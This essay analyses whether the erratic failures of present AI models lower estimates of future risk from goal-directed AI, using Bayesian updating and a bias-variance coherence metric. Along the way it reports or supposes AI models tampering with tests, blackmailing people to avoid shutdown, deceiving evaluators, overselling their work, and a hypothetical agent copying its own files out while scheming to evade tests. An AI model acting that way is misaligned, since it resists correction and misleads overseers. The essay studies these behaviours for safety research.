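# Inferring future AI risks from the failures of present models

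## The argument from erratic failures to lower risk

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often have to judge systems that nobody has built yet. One source of evidence is how present systems fail. Some researchers find this evidence partly reassuring. They point out that present AI models mostly fail erratically, making mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next and serve no consistent goal. The most feared scenario involves a machine that works steadily towards a goal its makers never wanted. These researchers conclude that if future systems fail as present ones do, that scenario is less likely than many people in the field had believed. Other researchers reply that the failures of present models are poor evidence about far more capable ones.

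### How a language model becomes an agent

The argument concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material and have it predict what comes next. An algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce the errors. The network learns the rules of grammar and the facts of geography because they help with prediction, without anyone writing them in. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

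The finished network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The software around it picks one fragment at random, according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice is random, the same question asked twice can get different answers.

Developers then add reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Pre-training teaches the model to imitate its material well, while reinforcement learning trains it to get results. Because this training depends on the score, a model can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. In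 one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. The user states a goal in ordinary words. The model writes an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes the next action. The loop can go on for hundreds of steps with nobody watching. Because an agent acts through tools, its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's bad paragraph. For example, it may delete a file, and running the model again will not restore it.

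### Two pictures of failure

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system tends to do and what its developers or users intend. This definition doesn't specify what happens inside the system when there is such a gap, and people picture this in two quite different ways.

In one of them, the system is competent but pursues the wrong goal. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, for example, they will close calls whether or not the customer still has a problem. Bengio and colleagues report a similar failure in a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and steered competently to the old location, a goal nobody had meant to teach it. Such an agent is a simple case of a goal-directed system, one whose behaviour is well explained as choosing actions because they bring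 about a certain outcome.

This pattern is harmless in a game but worrying in a system that outperforms people at planning, persuasion and computer security. Control over money, computers or institutions helps with almost any goal, so such a system might try to seize power as a step towards some other goal. It might also scheme, which means behaving well in training or testing to gain power later for an unintended goal, and testers would find this the hardest behaviour to catch.

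Other failures look more like accidents. According to Bengio and colleagues, a pop-up can make an agent fail at a whole task. An agent buying a train ticket, for example, might be distracted by the advertisement and never return to the timetable. The failure serves no purpose, and the agent might well buy the ticket on another run. Such accidents can still do serious harm. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites press coverage of a coding tool that wiped out a company's database in 2025 as a failure of this random-looking sort. It also gives the hypothetical example of a future nuclear plant that melts down because the AI in charge of it was distracted by reading French poetry.

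Erratic failures and the pursuit of a wrong goal call for different safeguards. Engineers have long guarded against accidents by duplicating critical parts, checking the work, and limiting how much a single error can break. These safeguards rely on errors being uncoordinated, whereas a system pursuing its own goal would plan around the checks. Erratic failures are also easier to notice early. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the machine-learning researcher who popularized the erratic-failure argument in 2023, observed that a muddled system will be visibly muddled throughout its development, while a system with a slightly wrong goal may seem cooperative until the error in its goal matters.

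### The three premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Present models fail mostly in erratic ways.
2. The gravest danger requires sustained pursuit of one goal.
3. More capable systems will fail as present ones do.

Therefore the danger from goal-directed systems is smaller than researchers had thought.

Experiments can test the claim about present models more directly than the argument's other claims. Hägele and colleagues started from the common observation that when a model gets something wrong, asking again often fixes it. To test the claim, they gave models the same task many times and measured how much of the models' error changed between attempts.

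In late 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly in the abilities that matter for AI research and development, and that those abilities were getting harder to measure. In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer each of four versions of a question correctly four times in a row, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

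Averaged over all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half to questions that it sometimes got right. Only the second half is erratic in the sense of varying between attempts. But the constant errors do not look goal-directed either. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and a model that miscounts the same mugs six times in a row is not trying to achieve anything by it. "Erratic" therefore covers two properties, varying between attempts and serving no purpose, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

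The claim about the gravest danger depends on what a catastrophe would require. Sohl-Dickstein summarised the usual story in four steps: AI reaches the level of the smartest humans; it goes well beyond them; it becomes extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal it has; and the goal turns out to be slightly wrong, with disastrous results. He criticised the third step for its unstated assumption that a very intelligent machine will also be single-minded. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that, for people to lose control of an AI system permanently, the system would probably have to carry out complex plans over long periods, evade oversight and resist attempts to stop it, combining several abilities in the right order. An agent that a pop-up can derail would fail early in such a plan.

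This claim covers only the "gravest" outcomes, those on the scale of human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. It does not cover a meltdown or a ruined database. It also does not apply when people deliberately direct an AI system to do harm, because those people can supply the persistence.

The argument depends most on the inference from present systems to more capable ones. Without it, the argument shows only that present models are unlikely to take over the world, which few people dispute. Hägele and colleagues give two reasons for the inference, though they say they have not tested the mechanism. First, they describe a language model as a dynamical system, meaning that its state moves step by step through a vast space of possibilities. Hardly any such systems steer towards one fixed target, so training has to instil that property. Second, small random deviations accumulate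 over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and in the real world an agent often cannot undo an action.

The point about rarity is weaker than it may seem. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (February 2026), RobertM quotes a rejoinder he had a language model write, which is that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, and training produced them anyway. Developers select strongly for useful behaviour rather than picking networks at random, and finishing long tasks is useful. Training has to make a system reliable at pursuing a target and also give it the right target, and it is still an open question which happens first. If reliability comes first, the result is a competent system with the wrong goal, whereas if the right target comes first, the result is a system that means well but makes mistakes, at least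 for a while.

The conclusion also applies only to goals that nobody trained for. In the blog post that accompanies their paper, Hägele and colleagues state that coherent pursuit of badly chosen goals that training rewarded remains a problem. They recommend relatively more work on reward hacking and on misspecified objectives, meaning training targets that differ from what the developers wanted. In the paper itself, they worry that when the target is wrong, growing capability will reduce both random errors and departures from the target, leaving the target itself as the main source of trouble. A very capable system with a misspecified objective would then fail consistently in one direction. So even on its proponents' account, the argument shifts concern to another source of wrong goals as much as it removes concern.

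The argument also doesn't establish how much smaller the risk is. "Smaller than researchers had thought" could mean a reduction by a tenth or by a factor of ten, and the three premises don't determine which. Each premise is a matter of degree: *mostly* erratic, *sustained* enough, failing *as* present systems do. Someone who is far from certain of each premise should lower their estimate of the risk somewhat, but perhaps not by much.

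### Supporters and critics

Sohl-Dickstein made this argument in 2023 as the "hot mess" theory, using a small survey in which acquaintances ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models for intelligence and for coherence. In 2026, Hägele and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme run by the AI developer Anthropic, used measurements instead of opinions and concluded that advanced systems are likely to fail in inconsistent ways that match no stable goal. Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote that paper, so the two works are better read as one line of thought than as independent confirmation.

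Critics dispute different premises of the argument. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, disputes its picture of present models. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that work sloppily, oversell the results and invent nonsensical excuses for stopping early. The account rests mostly on one person's experience with two Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced, and its author admits that it is hard to tell whether the models believed the excuses. If the pattern is real, though, the errors tend in one direction, making it seem that the agents have done the work.

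Bengio and colleagues take no position on the outcome and hold that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether and how the abilities and tendencies of today's models would carry over to a future loss of control. RobertM notes that AI companies are spending heavily to build systems that solve very hard problems over long periods, and he thinks the experiments could not have justified conclusions about future alignment even if they had come out the other way.

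## When an observation of today's models is evidence about future ones

RobertM objects that the experiments would have shown little about future alignment whatever their results. This is a claim about the strength of evidence, and judging it requires working out how much an observation of one system should change an estimate about another. Probability theory provides a rule for this, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

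### Updating in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The odds before an observation are the prior odds, and the odds after it are the posterior odds. What connects them is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

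posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' theorem, evidence affects the comparison between two hypotheses only through the ratio of its probability under one to its probability under the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. An observation that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimate, however striking it is.

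In a hypothetical example, a researcher puts the chance that future systems will coherently pursue unintended goals at 30%. The researcher then learns that present models fail erratically, and thinks this was 90% likely if future systems will not pursue such goals. How much the researcher should change the 30% estimate depends on how likely erratic failures were if future systems *will* pursue such goals.

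The researcher might think that coherent goals emerge only in systems far more capable than today's. Present models would then look erratic anyway with a probability of, say, 80%. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.9, or about 0.89, which lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.38 and the estimate from 30% to about 28%.

A colleague who also starts at 30% might expect coherent goals to develop gradually and to leave clear traces in present models. Failures as erratic as today's would then be only 30% likely. The colleague's ratio is one third, and their estimate falls to 12.5%.

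| Probability of erratic failures today if future systems will pursue unintended goals | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the observation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.89 | 28% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 22% |
| 30% | 0.33 | 12.5% |

These two people agree on the starting point and on what present models do. They disagree about a number that describes how present failures relate to future goals, so no test of present models measures it directly.

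We can also use these numbers to calculate what each of them should have concluded if the failures had been coherent. The researcher considered that result 20% likely if the claim is true and 10% likely if it is false, so the researcher's estimate would have risen to about 46%. The colleague's would have risen to 75%. Nobody can consistently treat a coherent result as alarming and an erratic one as meaningless. RobertM's position is consistent because it treats neither result as strong evidence, although critics of theories that place the whole change in the future complain that such theories predict nothing about the present.

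A calculation with two hypotheses may also leave out the true one. The Encyclopedia's example is medicine, where doctors may not yet have identified every disorder that could explain a patient's symptoms. Something similar may have happened with scheming. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, Fabien Roger attributes a lower estimate of the risk partly to reasons that, as far as Roger knows, nobody had publicly forecast.

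### Ten observations of similar models

Suppose observing one erratic model moves the estimate from 30% to 28%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.89. If ten such observations were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 0.31, bringing the estimate down to about 12%. Together they would be slightly stronger evidence than the colleague's single strong observation.

Observations are independent here if someone who already knew whether future systems will pursue unintended goals would get no help from one model's result in predicting the next. Results from present language models are clearly not independent, because developers train the models on much the same text, with much the same kind of network, and then reinforce them on similar tasks. After nine such models have failed erratically, almost anyone would expect the tenth to do so too, whatever they believed about future systems, so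 the tenth result has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern holds, each new generation of models will provide fewer independent observations than the one before.

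Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a figure on the loss. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors had been independent, all nine models should have been wrong together on fewer than one question. They were wrong together on 51. Kohli then used a standard formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that a correlated panel is worth:

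effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models of the same sort helps very little, because with this correlation the effective number can never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

If ten observations of erratic failure overlapped to the same degree, they would count as roughly 2.2 independent observations, and the estimate would fall from 30% to about 25% instead of 12%. This is only a rough guide, because Kohli measured shared mistakes about sentences, and nobody has measured the corresponding correlation for whether models pursue goals. That correlation could well be higher, since a property produced by the general training method would appear in every model trained that way.

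Once ten language models have been studied, observing a system built quite differently would add more evidence about future models than observing an eleventh language model. For the same reason, a pattern that holds across several training methods deserves more weight than the number of cases alone suggests.

### What has to carry over

When models are similar, observing a failure in ten of them provides less evidence than ten independent observations would, but the similarity can also make each observation more relevant to future models. If developers build the next system the same way they built the last ten, the last ten are a good guide to it. The inference depends on whether the future system resembles present ones in the respects that produce the failure. The observer should check whether the future system shares the cause of the failure, whether its training is similar, whether its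 situation is similar, and whether anyone filtered the failures before the observer saw them.

The cause of a failure matters because very different causes can produce the same symptom. An agent might abandon a long task because it lost track of earlier steps, or because its training rewarded finishing early, and better memory would fix only the first problem. Redwood Research traces the overselling it describes mainly to grading. When developers reinforce a model on tasks that are hard to check, work that merely looks complete can score well. Based on that diagnosis, Redwood's April 2026 essay makes different predictions for different kinds of task, which the symptom alone would give no reason to do. Redwood puts the chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks at about 70%, and the chance that it will be virtually gone at about 45%. It thinks similar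 misalignment will very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about them.

Training methods also change, sometimes within a year. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls that nobody could be sure in advance whether models would stay aligned as developers greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning. Among the first models trained with much more of it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often tampered with the tests meant to check its programs, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. A forecaster in 2023 who had studied only models with little reinforcement learning would have had little basis for predicting these failures or the improvement that Leike reports over the following months.

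A pattern found in one sample of models may not hold in another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, reports a correlation of −0.45 between general capability and scores on a misalignment test among 21 models, but +0.07 among 19 models added afterwards. With samples this small, the first correlation may have been partly chance, and the difference doesn't prove that anything about the models changed. But a forecaster who had extrapolated from the first 21 models to the next 19 would have been wrong.

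A model may also behave differently when its situation changes, even if its network stays the same. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that this can happen when a model is moved from a chat window into the software that turns it into an agent. Safety training concentrates on short exchanges, so it does little to shape what the model does late in a long task. The paper concedes that the evidence for consequential differences is still preliminary. Similarly, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Leike's team found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests. The resulting model noticed them less and also behaved better, and Leike concludes that test awareness played a fairly minor part in the improvement. This is useful evidence about one model, but Leike says it isn't evidence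 about other companies' models.

The biggest change in situation will come when people can no longer understand what models produce. Leike describes present alignment work as being on "easy mode" because people still can, which lets them write training examples, read records of a model's behaviour and check whether a fix has worked. Much of this would stop working, at least in its present form, with a system whose actions its developers could not follow. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" in an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that another researcher, Dalrymple, finds current models more aligned than he had anticipated, though the lower end of his range for existential risk from AI is still 5%. These positions are consistent, because good behaviour under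 supervision can be strong evidence about supervised systems and still be weak evidence about systems that nobody can supervise.

The last condition, selection, is the easiest to overlook. Developers study failures to remove them, so outsiders mostly see those that remain. Leike reports that most of the early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded to this purposeful failure with targeted training examples. Leike says the rate of what the company calls agentic misalignment has been essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Anyone who surveyed only the later models would find erratic failures and very few purposeful ones, partly because Anthropic had trained those out.

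A hypothetical example shows how strong this filter could be. Suppose that 50 of the 100 serious failures found during development were coherent and 50 were erratic. Coherent failures are plausibly easier to remove because they recur under the same conditions, so developers can reproduce them. If developers eliminated 90% of the coherent failures and half of the erratic ones, 5 coherent and 25 erratic failures would remain. An outside observer would conclude that only one failure in six was coherent, even though training had produced equal numbers.

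If a modest amount of extra training really removes purposeful misbehaviour from today's models, future developers may be able to remove it too. This is a large part of why Leike has become more optimistic. The inference depends on whether the training removed the tendency or only the cases that the tests could detect. Companies keep the training methods whose models behave well in use, which selects for models that are well behaved throughout. Redwood Research raises the possibility that this also selects for models that game their training while keeping the bad behaviour out of ordinary use, such as schemers. Good behaviour after such selection is likely in both cases, so it is weaker evidence that a model is well behaved throughout than it first appears.

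### A forecast of updates made in advance

People usually decide what an observation means after they have seen it, when it is tempting to choose likelihoods that suit a conclusion they have already reached. In the Redwood Research essay "How will we update about scheming?" (January 2025), Ryan Greenblatt tried to decide beforehand. He gave about a 25% chance that the first AI systems able to make top human experts obsolete would be scheming, and discussed what would change that estimate. The evidence he considered included properties of the systems, above all how much goal-directed reasoning they could do without writing it down where people can read it, and findings such as catching a model scheming.

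A 25% chance that the systems are scheming is odds of 1 to 3. An observation would have to be three times as likely if they are not scheming as if they are to lower that chance to 10% (odds of 1 to 9), and three times as likely if they are scheming to raise it to 50% (odds of 1 to 1). Many findings about present models are much weaker evidence than that, especially after allowing for selection and for the overlap between models.

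The possible changes in an estimate, weighted by their probabilities, should cancel out. Someone who was sure that the coming evidence would lower their estimate should have lowered it already. For example, a person who puts the probability of scheming at 25% might expect, with 80% probability, to see reassuring evidence that lowers the estimate to 15%. In the other 20% of cases, the estimate must rise to 65%, because 0.8 × 15% plus 0.2 × 65% is 25%. Such a person would see small reductions most of the time, even with a large risk of bad news still ahead, so a run of them is compatible with taking scheming seriously.

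The properties on Greenblatt's list, unlike the findings, help determine whether observations of today's models will transfer to future ones at all. One such property is whether a model reasons in readable text, which is hardly a failure or the absence of one. Experience with today's readable models remains relevant if future systems keep reasoning in words that people can inspect. But if developers move to systems that do most of their reasoning internally, much of that experience will be about a different kind of system, and current methods of looking for scheming will also work less well.

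By 2026, Greenblatt was describing the ordinary misbehaviour of present models as "some evidence" about future alignment, though the relationship between the two is complicated. In the same essay, written for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also treats this misbehaviour as evidence about the companies. If a developer releases a model that oversells its work and describes that model as well aligned, this shows something about how the developer operates in a hurry. Inferring from companies has an advantage over inferring from one model to the next, because the next system may have a new design, but the same few companies will probably build it under similar pressure.

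### Reasoning from present misalignment to greater risk

An argument from present models can also reach a worrying conclusion. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), the philosopher Leonard Dung starts from failures of present systems and concludes that aligning more capable ones will probably be harder. If we test the reassuring argument against the conditions for transfer, we should test this one against them too.

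Dung examines two cases. The first is ChatGPT as it was in January 2023. It confidently made false statements, at one point insisting that 47 is larger than 64, and users could coax it into racist remarks despite training meant to prevent them. The second is an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in one spot, repeatedly crashing into another boat and a wall, and earned more points than any boat could by racing properly.

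Dung argues that neither failure came from a lack of ability, since racing normally is easier than finding the exploit. Dung draws five general features of misalignment from the two cases. Misalignment is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect, it is hard to remedy, it does not depend on one method of training, and it makes systems less useful. Some degree of misalignment is also the default result of machine learning, and developers can often prevent it only through long trial and error.

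Some of these features could reduce the danger. A misaligned system is less useful, so companies have a reason not to deploy it. Dung also grants that a more capable model may learn more from human feedback, generalise it better and so behave better. But Dung argues that people will find it harder to judge outputs they can't fully understand, and that a more capable system will be better at finding gaps between its reward and what its designers intended. A system that understood its own training might also scheme until it was strong enough to resist correction. Developers could not then rely on trial and error, because the first serious error might be permanent.

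The evidence for a shared cause is strongest for reward hacking. The boat agent in CoastRunners failed because the score didn't fully measure what OpenAI wanted, and a more capable agent would not have fixed that. Developers still train models on imperfect measures, so the cause remains. The boat agent and ChatGPT also differ more from each other than ten chatbots would, so a feature found in both is stronger evidence about future models. OpenAI trained the boat agent by reinforcement learning in a game, whereas ChatGPT learned mostly by predicting text before human raters shaped it.

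Selection is a much bigger problem. Dung chose the two systems because they had failed, and acknowledges that the method is not exhaustive and that other cases might show other features. But examples picked for their failures cannot show how common failure is, so they give little support to the claim that misalignment is the default. In early 2023, a philosopher looking for two misaligned systems was almost certain to find them, whether or not advanced AI would later prove hard to align. The existence of the examples alone therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and any force the argument has must come from the details of how the failures arose.

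Dung took the persistence of ChatGPT's faults as evidence that misalignment is hard to remedy, but Leike's later account of 2025 describes simple interventions that worked very well. Those successes weaken the claim that misalignment is hard to remedy, one of the five features, as a generalisation about present systems. They don't refute Dung, because they came while people could still read the outputs.

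The evidence that reward hacking grows with capability is also mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets and compared larger and smaller models from the same families. In some families the larger model broke the rules more, but in others it behaved better, apparently because it recognised the ethical or legal problem and refused the shortcut. The paper concludes that scale "does not have a fixed safety direction". If that is right, we can't predict whether a more capable future system will behave better or worse without also knowing what its training taught it to prioritise.

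The most serious steps in Dung's argument fail the condition of similar situation because they concern situations that neither system was in. ChatGPT did not resist being shut down, and the boat-racing system did not fake good behavior while waiting for a chance to escape. Dung derives these possibilities from the theoretical premise that self-preservation and power help with almost any goal, which the paper does not evaluate. The present cases make it more plausible that a future system would have a somewhat wrong goal, but they are much weaker evidence that it would pursue that goal with the persistence and foresight a takeover requires.

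Dung's definition of a goal widens this gap, because a system has a goal under it whenever describing the system that way helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. A chatbot that makes things up can then count as pursuing the wrong goal, even if its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Someone could therefore accept everything Dung says about ChatGPT and still believe that present models fail erratically.

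## Measuring whether errors are consistent

In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues published the best-known test of whether present models fail erratically. The test grew out of Sohl-Dickstein's survey.

### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein wanted to know whether more intelligent systems are also more coherent, in the sense of working consistently towards well-defined goals. Neither quality has an accepted measure, so he asked 14 acquaintances to judge. All had or were studying for a doctorate, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in total. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. One person filled two of these roles. Nobody ranked the entities on both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his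 hypothesis, so they couldn't arrange one ranking to fit the other.

Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, whether they were living creatures, organisations or AI models. The raters thought AI models were far less coherent than living creatures at the same level of judged intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot and its results as suggestive.

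The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. This may be because the instructions explained coherence in three ways: how well the entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of one fixed goal, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A large charity with many unrelated projects might do badly on the first and well on the last. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may judge an animal incoherent when they don't understand what it is doing. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people can explain fewer of its actions.

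Even if the raters were right, a less coherent entity could still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treated effectiveness as roughly an entity's raw ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. If ability quadruples while the fraction halves, effectiveness doubles.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters' opinions with a calculation on the models' own mistakes. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has bias, because the error is the same every time. A scale whose readings scatter around the true weight has variance. Statisticians have long split error into these two parts, and the study applied the split to repeated attempts by an AI model:

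error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model fails in the same way on every attempt, and 1 means that all of its error varies between attempts. Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure what kind of errors a model makes separately from how many it makes. A worked example shows that their measure doesn't completely separate the two.

If a question has four options and A is correct, we can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of one attempt is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer. It is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, because two of the four numbers are off by 1. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is the average squared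 distance between the individual answers and that average.

A model that always answers B has a bias² of 2, a variance of 0, and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that answers A half the time and B the other half has an average answer of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Its bias² is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and its variance is also 0.5, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The table adds two models that are right 90% of the time.

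| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

When they err, one of the last two models always gives the same wrong answer, while the other spreads its errors over all the wrong options. Yet they score 0.90 and 0.93, because at this error rate the score depends mostly on how often the model errs.

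### A rare mistake that is always the same

The single-mistake case has a simple general form. Suppose a model gives the correct answer except on a random fraction *e* of attempts, when it always makes the same mistake. Its average answer is (1 − *e*, *e*, 0, 0). Bias² is then 2*e*², and the total error is 2*e*. Bias therefore makes up a share *e* of the error, which leaves:

error-incoherence = 1 − *e*

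A hypothetical agent does its job properly on 99% of attempts. On the other 1%, it copies its own files to an outside server, always by the same method and for the same reason. Only the timing of this failure is random, but the agent scores 0.99, which makes its failures look almost entirely accidental.

The result changes if particular tasks trigger the behaviour. Suppose one task in a set of 100 makes the agent copy its files every time, and the other 99 never do. The agent still misbehaves on 1% of all attempts, but all of its error is now bias, so its error-incoherence over the set is 0. A test can find this behaviour only if it includes that one task. Error-incoherence therefore measures whether a failure recurs on the same task, not whether the failure serves a purpose.

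RobertM complained that the study basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers. One of the researchers behind the study replied that a schemer fits the framework well, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that people don't want, which is bias. By the arithmetic above, the reply is right about a schemer that misbehaves on most attempts at some task in the test. It doesn't cover a schemer that behaves well throughout testing, which adds no error of either kind, or one that misbehaves rarely and unpredictably. A commenter on RobertM's post argued that a capable system might do the latter because the best strategy in many games is to randomise.

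The study's main results on multiple-choice tests use a more extreme, logarithmic version of the formula. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each answer is a single letter, the score is roughly the share of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the share that miss the correct answer. Whenever the most common answer is correct, these shares are equal and the score is close to 1, however rarely the model errs.

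Graham and colleagues ran the study's own code on invented answers to a three-option question. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, and a model that spreads its answers evenly over all three options scores 0.940. The nearly perfect model is therefore scored as slightly more erratic than one that is guessing. The same problem occurs with squared error, where the nearly perfect model scores 0.89 and the guesser scores 0.5.

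### What the study tested

The study tested the leading reasoning models of summer 2025, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They included Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family, which anyone can download in several sizes. To compare models of different sizes, the study added two more downloadable families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

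The tasks came from existing benchmarks. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and automatic tests check the results. A fourth set contains questions about safety, such as how a model would feel about its developers shutting it down.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at every question, because their estimates of bias and variance stabilized at around that number. For each exam question, they collected three attempts with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question. The variance therefore includes the model's sensitivity to the examples as well as its random choice of words. Thirty attempts are enough to describe common errors but can easily miss rare ones. A failure that occurs on 1% of attempts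 has a 74% chance of never appearing in 30 attempts at one question.

In the study's main multiple-choice results, the leading models assigned a probability to each option instead of picking a letter. This format could make them look less erratic, because an unsure model can divide the probability among several options instead of guessing one. The study reports the same overall pattern when models had to pick a letter.

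### Longer reasoning

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found this pattern for every model and every kind of task. In the programming tasks, where they counted actions instead of words, errors varied more when the models took more actions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

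The study found that accuracy fell and error-incoherence rose on harder tasks. One commenter called this trivially obvious because anyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes don't automatically mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. If a model made the same mistake more often on harder questions, its error-incoherence would fall, since the score is 1 − *e*, where *e* is how often it makes that mistake. The models' mistakes must therefore also have become more varied.

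Errors in the answer keys might explain part of the rise. The calculation assumes that every key is correct, so a model that reliably gives the true answer looks consistently mistaken when the key is wrong. On easy questions, where models make few real errors, wrong keys could account for much of the measured error and make it look like bias.

A more serious problem is that models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To try to rule this out, the study split the attempts at each question into those with shorter reasoning than the median and those with longer reasoning. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were much more variable.

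A second critic on LessWrong, the forum where RobertM's post appeared, accepted the correlation but not this explanation. The critic argued that on many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can be made to support almost any of them. If so, longer attempts will produce more varied answers because of how the questions are built, whichever model is answering. The critic concluded that the experiment can't support claims about the models themselves.

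The study's results on reasoning budgets partly support this objection. A reasoning budget is a limit that users can set on how much a model reasons. When Hägele and colleagues raised the limit on GPQA, the models answered more accurately, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself made errors erratic, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is already struggling with the problem. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets are better at backtracking and correcting themselves, but the models' developers don't publish how the budgets work.

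The critic's explanation matters less for simply predicting how current models will fail. If long tasks allow many different mistakes, agents will fail on them in many different ways, whatever the reason. The explanation matters more for the claim that thinking for longer makes a model less purposeful, which the experiments don't establish.

### Larger models

The results by model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable connections in the network) reasoned about them, and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models had less bias and less variance in every group. On easy questions, variance shrank faster than bias, so error-incoherence fell with size. On the hardest questions, variance shrank more slowly than bias, so error-incoherence rose. It also rose on the hardest questions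 for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

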